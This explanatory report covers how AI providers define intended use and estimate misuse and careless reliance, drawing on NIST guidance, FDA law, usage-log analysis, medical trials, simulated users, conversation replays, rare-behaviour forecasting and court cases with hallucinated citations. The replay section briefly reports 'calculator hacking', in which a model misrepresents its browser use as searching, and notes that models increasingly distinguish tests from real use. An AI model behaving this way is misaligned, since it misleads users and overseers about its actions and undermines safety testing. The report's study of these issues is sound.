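The guidance is still a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second version until 15 March 2025. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidance as an active initiative as of August 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order on which the guidance is partly based in January 2025.

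Commenters included the civil liberties group CDT (2025) and the research centre GovAI, whose response, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, is titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Two other responses bear directly on intended use. ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked the institute to separate predictable risks, as in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. It also called for a way to report misuse after release. The software industry group SIIA objected that nobody can yet measure misuse risk well, and suggested labelling some practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists. That is a reasonable request, but a developer that treated estimating misuse as aspirational would find out about misuse only after it happened.

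### How providers write their own intended use

Providers define intended use through three kinds of text. Usage policies forbid certain purposes. Terms of service set out the contract, including who bears the risk. Disclaimers appear in the product itself, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box telling users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

A device maker states one intended use, whereas a model's usage policy lists the forbidden uses. If the policy is the only guide, everything it does not forbid is arguably intended, including a vast range of activity that nobody at the company has analysed task by task.

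Usage policies also deal mostly with what people use a model for, and much less with how carefully they use it. They permit using a model to write a company's accounts, and only the disclaimer addresses sending those accounts to a client unchecked. A disclaimer is a weak control, but it can help the provider, which may later argue that anyone who failed to check the output was misusing the product. OpenAI has made this argument in court, citing its terms.

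A policy can also forbid a use while the product continues to support something very close to it. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a suitable professional is involved. When some users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing their health, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

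### Health advice and the edge of device law

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. A sleep-tracking app is generally not a device if it is sold to encourage better habits, but the same app is a device if it is sold to detect sleep apnoea.

In 2016 Congress excluded two relevant kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The other supports decisions by health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A chatbot that gives a patient a schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine fits neither description. A general chatbot stays outside device law mainly because its maker does not offer it for that purpose.

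In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI described it as supporting medical care and not intended for diagnosis or treatment, a distinction that can be hard to draw. It also said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Many of those questions are surely about diet or exercise, but with that many people asking, OpenAI should expect requests for a diagnosis.

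FDA regulations allow the agency to look beyond a maker's stated purpose to its "objective intent", which can be inferred from advertising, the product's design, or the maker's knowledge that people use it for something the label does not mention. Under a 2021 amendment, a maker's knowledge that health professionals use an authorised device for another purpose is not enough by itself to show that the maker intends that use. The amendment protects doctors' freedom to depart from a label, and does not mention patients who consult a product the agency never reviewed. On paper, then, the FDA has some room to argue that a chatbot's popularity as a source of diagnoses is evidence of its intended use.

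The agency has moved in the other direction. In January 2026 it loosened parts of its guidance on wellness products and on software for clinicians. Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, told Fox Business that software that simply provides information can do so without FDA regulation. The agency takes more interest in products that claim to treat a condition. In November 2025 its advisers met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had then authorised. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore needs to deal with the FDA, while a company whose general chatbot has much the same conversations with depressed people usually does not.

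The present rule, which depends on the purpose a company states, rewards the wrong behaviour. A company that openly offers medical advice, identifies the critical tasks and tests them on patients must meet all the requirements of device regulation, while one that disclaims the purpose can avoid them, even if more people rely on its answers. There are still good reasons for restraint, since a rule based on what people ask would also cover search engines, and a frightened person at midnight may be better off with a decent answer than with a refusal.

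### What could replace a stated purpose

One alternative is to define intended use for each product or feature rather than for the model. A hiring tool, a health tab and a coding agent each have a purpose the provider can write down, even if the same model runs all three. The provider can then list the tasks, find the critical ones and test them with suitable users. This approach works least well for the general chat box, which has no such purpose. If the health tab has careful safeguards and the chat box next to it answers the same questions without them, people will use whichever is more convenient.

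Regulators could instead look at how people actually use a model. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that lawyers have not settled whether EU authorities may look past a provider's stated intent. The FDA's rule on objective intent already allows this to some extent. Observed use is hard to disguise with careful drafting, but the evidence arrives only after release, and relying on it could discourage companies from monitoring use. Regulators would also need a threshold, and percentages can mislead. If a chatbot handled a billion conversations a week and 0.1% of them were about changing the dose of a prescription drug, the share would look trivial, but the count would be a million a week. Common use is also not necessarily acceptable. If most customers gave their agents full access, the provider would have to plan for it even though it might be unsafe.

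A provider can test a model's capabilities before release, and this approach suits rare, catastrophic harms, where waiting for evidence from users would be reckless. Both the EU's model rules and the NIST draft rely on it heavily. It is not enough for anticipating everyday carelessness, because a provider can know that a model is able to delete files, give dosing advice and rank applicants without knowing which of these people will ask for, or whether they will check the result.

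For ordinary users, the feature is probably the best starting point for defining intended use, provided that observed use can change the definition. If a provider found that a million people a week were asking its chat box about doses, it would have to treat that as one of the chat box's purposes and test it accordingly, or change the product so that fewer people relied on it for doses; forbidding such use in the terms would not be enough.

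## How can a provider estimate what users will do?

A provider can study records of past use, watch people try the product, or run simulations before release. No single method gives the whole answer, because harm from careless use depends on several things at once. For one kind of misuse, a rough estimate is:

expected harms = users × share who try it × chance of a harmful response × chance that the user acts on it

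Suppose, hypothetically, that a million people use a chatbot each week and 1% of them ask about changing the dose of a medicine. If one reply in a thousand is dangerous and 30% of the people who receive one follow it, the provider should expect about three harmful events a week. Usage logs are good for measuring how many people ask, simulations can measure how the model replies, and trials with real people show what they do with the reply.

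### Usage logs

The most direct evidence is what people already do with a provider's models. Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive, so Anthropic built a system in which language models do most of the reading. *Clio* (2024) explains that the system describes each conversation by features such as the task, groups similar conversations, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy. Analysts do not have to list the expected uses first, so the system can reveal uses the company never considered.

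Clio's privacy protections make rare behaviour harder to see. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's results, Clio removes groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50. If a provider samples a million conversations and one in 50,000 is about reducing epilepsy medicine, the 20 conversations on that subject would be too few to keep as a separate group. If Clio put them into a larger group about medicines, the summary might not mention them. A sample of ten million would include about 200, enough to keep the group.

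Conversation logs also don't record what users do afterward. A log can show that an accountant asked a model to add up a client's expenses, but not whether she checked the total before sending it.

### Incident databases

Incident databases record harms, and a provider can work back from these to the uses that led to them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) combined three public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system contributed to harm. About two-thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports about AI. An AI model labelled every incident under written rules, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100.

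The rules include a code for intended use and misuse:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Within purpose | Someone used the system for what it is evidently for, even if its errors, bias or design caused the harm |
| Misuse | Someone used it in a way that did not fit the provider's purpose, even if it worked as designed |
| Unclear | The records do not show how anyone used it |

For misuse, the coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. Coders are told not to judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which the rules treat as a legal question. The paper presents its results by type of risk and gives no total for this code, so it does not show what share of incidents involved misuse, let alone foreseeable misuse.

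Even from a total, a provider could learn little about carelessness. An accountant who sends a client wrong figures from a model has used the model for an ordinary purpose, so the incident would count as "within purpose". It fits better in the paper's separate category for overreliance and unsafe use, in which people trust or depend on a system inappropriately. The paper's largest relevant category, malicious actors and misuse, contains 3,828 incidents, about 43% of the total, but it covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

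Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had warned investors about the risks that later caused harm. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers could match 1,901 incidents to filings made before and after them. In half of these incidents (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

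The results for overreliance and fraud differed:

- Overreliance was one of several risk types for which 55% to 64% of incidents went undisclosed. Tesla disclosed the risks of its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap left similar risks from their chatbots largely undisclosed.
- For fraud, scams and manipulation, the figure was 42%. In most of these cases a user or third party had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook.

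Companies were also more likely to add fraud to their filings after an incident. When a company had not already disclosed fraud as a risk, 25% of fraud incidents led it to do so, compared with 9% for all incidents.

A company that leaves a risk out of a filing may still have foreseen it but thought it too small to matter to investors. A disclosure is more useful evidence, since a company that has warned investors about a kind of harm will struggle to call it unforeseeable in court. But the warnings are often vague. Nearly half of the matches the researchers checked rested on general statements, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed."

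All three databases undercount harm because they depend on press coverage. Journalists report deaths, lawsuits and embarrassments at famous companies, but few would write about a wrong total in a client's accounts. The researchers warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents, so their disclosures add little to the press coverage.

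The databases also lack a denominator, such as the number of people using a product. A rise in reported incidents could mean that a product has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that reporters have become more interested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly report in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. Incident databases still help providers find things to investigate, especially under the Johner Institute's rule that one occurrence makes an action foreseeable.

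### Trials with real people

A trial can show what people do with a model's answers, which neither logs nor press reports reliably record. The best example is the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on which of five courses of action was best, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms.

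The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind that choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group, then gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

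| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. A provider that tested only the models would have expected users to miss the relevant conditions about one time in twenty, but users missed them about two times in three.

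In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the person added symptoms later. The models' advice also changed sharply with small differences in what people wrote. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room. It correctly told the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

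More information was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

The trial has limits as a forecast. It took place in 2024 with models that are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants were also role-playing. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and may leave out less, but may also be frightened. The researchers consider it unclear whether better medical knowledge in newer models will help real users.

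In a more recent trial, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 16 questions each to 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. The invitations did not mention that the model's answers would sometimes be wrong. This matters in any test of careless use, because people who expect mistakes will probably look for them.

Like tests of medical devices, most trials are too small to reveal rare events and too short to reveal habits.

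### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the user. In τ-bench, for example, a simulated customer talks to an agent that has to use tools and follow company policy. A provider can run thousands of these conversations overnight and repeat them whenever the product changes.

Bean and colleagues tested this method by repeating their trial with GPT-4o in the role of the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, as the table shows, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none.

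The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on the course of action in one scenario than in another, people scored only two to three points higher, with wide margins of error. A perfect simulation would have matched the full ten points. For identifying conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. A provider using these simulations to decide which medical topics needed extra safeguards could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

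Simulated users also differ from real ones outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated users gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agents more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

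A simulated user that is more patient and cooperative than a person is especially unsuitable for predicting corner-cutting. It has no deadline, and it doesn't get bored by the fiftieth permission prompt unless someone tells it to. A designer can instruct it to skip warnings, but then the rate of skipping is the designer's assumption, not a finding. *UserProxyBench* (2026) provides a way to check whether simulated users follow their instructions, and states that this does not measure how human they seem.

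Simulated users are still useful for finding faults, because a conversation that makes an agent fail reveals a real fault even if a simulated user started it. To estimate how often people will trigger that fault, the provider needs data from people.

### Replaying past conversations

Another way to avoid inventing users is to borrow their words from earlier conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe how OpenAI does this:

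1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same counts on real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where it changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right.

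Models also seem less likely to recognize replays as tests. When the researchers asked a model whether conversations were tests, it said yes for at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test, but for only about 5% of replays and about 5% of real conversations. This helps because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

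The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a provider most needs to know about. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

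A deeper limitation is that the user's side of the conversation is fixed. A replay shows how a new model would respond to last month's requests, but not whether people will believe the reply or bring riskier tasks to a more capable model. The main study also left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so it provides little evidence about employees who give an office agent too much access.

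Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the very damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using copies of the original code and records of earlier actions. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had these materials, a judge model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. The technique is promising, but AI company employees are not typical users.

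Outsiders lack access to private logs, so the researchers tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. OpenAI had seen little reason to expect WildChat to work this well, because people may not share their most sensitive conversations and the way they use AI has changed since the data was collected.

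### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a provider that replays a million of them has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from near misses.

Their method relies on the fact that a model's replies vary. A request that the model refuses today might succeed once in ten thousand attempts. For each test request, the researchers estimate this probability, *p*, even if the model has never actually produced the harmful reply. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the highest-scoring requests, the relationship between a score and the share of requests above it is often close to a straight line:

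log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it. To forecast the worst request among 100,000, they find the score at which the line predicts a share of one in 100,000.

A harmful reply can be likely overall even if no single request is especially dangerous. If independent requests have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)… For a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is about 63%.

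In one set of tests, the researchers used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. This is precise enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one, but not to predict the number of victims. Across their tests of this kind, forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

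The tests used older Claude models and requests written by AI, and no single forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in scale. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, though they acknowledge that people may change how they use a model as they learn what it can do.

Other researchers try to produce examples of rare behaviour so that developers can study them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of doing this and finds that no earlier training method beats a simple baseline, which samples the model repeatedly to collect genuine examples, then trains it on them. The baseline needs a lot of sampling when the behaviour is very rare.

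### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose 10,000 people test a new feature for a week and none of them comes to harm. The formula that shows what 15 testers can miss also gives an upper limit on *p*, each person's chance of a harmful event. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the number of people approximates it for any large test without a harmful event. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). At that scale, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 360,000 affected people a week.

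| People tested without harm | 95% upper bound | Affected people a week among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |

The true number could be zero. The calculation shows only how much harm the test failed to rule out, and it rests on several assumptions:

- All 1.2 billion people use the feature as often as the testers did. If only 5% of them use it, the figure falls to 18,000. This is why *exposure*, meaning how many people use a feature and how often, matters as much as the error rate.
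- The testers are a random sample of users. Volunteers who read the instructions would make the feature look safer than it is.
- One tester's result does not affect another's. If the 10,000 testers worked at 200 companies and each company's IT department chose the agent's settings, the test might be closer to a sample of 200, with an upper bound of about 1.5%.
- The provider notices every harmful event. If it would notice only half of them, the upper bound doubles.
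- People behave the same way after release as they did in the test.

To bring the upper bound down to 100 affected people a week, a provider would need about 36 million people to use the feature for a week without harm. No trial includes that many people, but the early part of a release can.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a provider gives a feature to a small share of users, watches for problems, and expands access if it finds none. Unlike a simulation, this involves real people with real tasks, and the provider can stop before the feature reaches everyone.

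A first stage of 1% of 1.2 billion users would include 12 million people. A week without harm would lower the upper bound to about 300 affected people a week at full scale. But these users bear the risk. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the first stage would harm 3,600 people in its first week. Starting with 10,000 people would harm about three, and a provider watching closely might learn enough from those cases to stop.

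Jones and colleagues warn that a model may seem safe in a limited beta test and then fail when it handles billions of requests. The first users may also be unrepresentative. A provider that starts with enthusiasts who asked for early access learns little about employees whose manager later turns the agent on for the whole office. Choosing users at random within each important group would help.

The length of each stage matters as well as its size. If twelve million people use an agent for one week, the provider can estimate very precisely how people behave in their first week, but learns little about how they behave later.

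### Why an estimate expires

People learn from experience which precautions seem unnecessary. Someone who checks an agent's first twenty emails and finds no mistakes has a good reason to check the next twenty less carefully. The flight-simulator experiments found the same complacency.

Harm can increase greatly as users check less, even if the product stays the same. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one action out of 1,000, and users in their first week check 90% of its actions and catch every mistake in the ones they check. One action in 10,000 then causes harm. If the same users check only half of its actions after three months, the rate rises to five in 10,000. If a new version then made half as many mistakes, the rate would still be 2.5 times what it was in the first week.

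Users' trust in an agent can fall as well as grow. A user who loses an important file may become more careful or stop using the agent. A provider therefore has to measure how behaviour changes, because it can't correct an early estimate by adding a fixed allowance for complacency.

Williams and colleagues say future conversations may also differ from past ones because of new applications, world events, added tools and seasonal patterns, among other reasons. In their data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations.

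Averages across all users can hide the fact that users become more careless over time. Suppose new users leave 10% of an agent's actions unchecked and experienced users leave 50%. If half the users are new, the average is 30%. If an advertising campaign raises the share of new users to three-quarters, the average falls to 20%, although nobody has become more careful. A provider can avoid being misled by following people who started at the same time and comparing their behaviour after a week, a month and three months.

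## What do people do with chatbots that providers did not intend?

People cite chatbot-invented cases in court, turn to chatbots during mental health crises, use them while under age, and let them make personal decisions. Providers could have predicted all four uses in broad outline before release. We find it hard to tell which is most common because the best figures are counts of different things: court decisions, weekly users, teenagers and conversations.

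### Invented court citations

Chatbots sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce false statements that look plausible. A lawyer who asks for precedents may get cases that never existed. The Oxford-led medical trial measured how people misuse a model's answers under test conditions. Court filings show what people do with unchecked answers in real life, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the citations, and a judge who finds a fake often writes about it.

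In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The case appears in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but it cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Some of these cases ended in a warning rather than a penalty.

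People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases, about 59%, and lawyers for 587. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), finds this unsurprising because most Americans cannot afford a lawyer. She calls it a "scandal" that free or cheap AI tools have failed so many of them. A tenant who believes that a chatbot looks up real cases has made a use error. A lawyer in 2026 has much less excuse for the same belief, after three years of published penalties.

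Those penalties have not stopped the problem, but the number of cases may have stopped accelerating. Combining Charlotin's count from May 2026 with Vaquill's and with two earlier ones from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the following pace:

| Period | Cases added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 541 | 2.8 |
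| 16 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 765 | 5.0 |
| 17 May to 10 October 2026 | 729 | 5.0 |

The levelling-off could mean that warnings have begun to work, or just that one researcher can add only about five cases a day. The trend still looks bad among American lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The daily pace in 2026 is more than twice that of 2025.

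None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. If such filings tripled while cases with fake citations doubled, the share with fake citations would have fallen by a third. In that case, the warnings might be working even though the database grew.

Penalties may have a limited effect. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. American lawyers paid a median of $3,000 in the cases that record a payment, although the largest payment exceeds $110,000 and one federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Courts have also tied the size of the penalty to what lawyers did after someone caught the error, which gives lawyers a good reason to confess but less reason to check in the first place. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that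 it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

There are still serious cases of lawyers filing false AI-generated material in court. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained police testimony ChatGPT had made up.

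Telling lawyers to avoid general chatbots would not prevent all hallucinations, because specialised legal research tools also produce them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was foreseeable that people would rely on its output without checking it enough. The flight-simulator experiments of 1993 had already shown that busy people check a machine too little when it seems dependable, and a chatbot that writes fluent legal prose seems dependable. Fake precedents in particular were harder to predict, though a provider that listed professions in which a false statement can do serious harm would soon have thought of law. After *Mata*, any provider releasing a new model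 had a known example of the problem.

### People in crisis

The most detailed public figures on distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The Decoder converted the shares of weekly users into people, using a total of 800 million:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
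| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people twice. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

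OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, having outside mental health experts review them, and using an automated system to find matching conversations in real traffic. OpenAI calls the results initial estimates that may change significantly. It also accepts some false alarms, because a stricter system would miss more people in danger.

When the behaviour is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million show signs of suicidal planning. A system that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, about 700 people, would report 1,500 people, or 0.15% instead of the true 0.1%. Nearly half of its flags would be wrong. A system that missed more people and raised fewer false alarms would report too few. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector, so 1.2 million is best read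 as "probably somewhere around a million".

OpenAI has since updated its user total but not the percentages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and by September the company had 1.2 billion. If the share showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people a week. The share may well have changed, but growth in the number of users alone can add hundreds of thousands of people to this group.

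OpenAI could have foreseen this use without any chat logs. The company itself says that mental health symptoms and emotional distress are "universally present in human societies", so a product that talks with hundreds of millions of people will talk with many who are in crisis. OpenAI could not have known the exact share in advance, or how its models would behave in very long conversations, but it did not need to know either to start testing. It had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it did not announce until October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, that it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models.

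Emotional attachment was predictable too, if less obviously, as the early worries that the Character.AI lawsuit attributes to Google employees suggest.

These percentages cover people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, many of whom were presumably unwell before they opened it. To find out whether ChatGPT made them worse, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it, or follow the same people over time. The weekly share would look the same whether the chatbot harmed some users or persuaded others to get help. The families suing OpenAI rely instead on individual chat logs, and these percentages can neither prove nor refute their claims.

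NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case suggests that a chatbot that is always available may make it easier to avoid telling anyone who could intervene, but we cannot know whether she would otherwise have told someone.

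### Children and teenagers

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that the sample was weighted to represent teenagers who live with their parents, and that nearly a third used a chatbot at least once a day. According to Scientific American, 59% used ChatGPT, 23% used Google's Gemini and 20% used Meta AI.

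Much of this use is within the rules. OpenAI's terms let teenagers use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, so the 59% includes both those who have permission and those who never asked. The survey also excludes children under 13, for whom good figures are hardest to find. Young children are difficult to survey, and a provider's records will show a ten-year-old who claims to be 30 as an adult unless something else reveals the child's age.

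OpenAI's figures have the same weakness. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's finding that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. The company can count only the teenagers it has identified. An average is also a poor measure of heavy use, which matters most here. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2% would be 200,000.

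OpenAI gives a more favourable picture in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), reporting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. This is a fair reason not to assume that every young user is being harmed. But it does not rule out riskier use by the same teenagers, since someone who asks for help with algebra may also talk to the chatbot about self-harm.

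Use by minors was the easiest of the four to foresee, because teenagers had been joining online services for years and the permission rule would be unnecessary if they did not want to use ChatGPT. Since August 2026 it has also been an intended use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version for people who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) reports a dispute over one of the new protections. Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, found that alerts to parents often came late or not at all, while OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how the alerts really work.

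### Handing over personal decisions

Some people ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative, accept its verdict, and send the break-up message it writes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure how often such conversations occur. Most of their data came from about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

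The researchers call a person *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. It took three forms:

- *Reality distortion*: the model endorses or supplies doubtful beliefs, for example by confirming that the user's colleagues are spying on them.
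- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the model decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- *Action distortion*: the user has the model make personal decisions or write personal messages, and follows it closely.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Anthropic's Clio system to group similar conversations and describe the patterns in them. Anthropic published the approximate rates:

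| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but by that measure a "moderate" rating agrees with a "severe" one. Moderate action distortion was about 50 times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated even a few per cent of moderate cases as severe, the severe rate could double or more. The first filter also removed roughly a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise.

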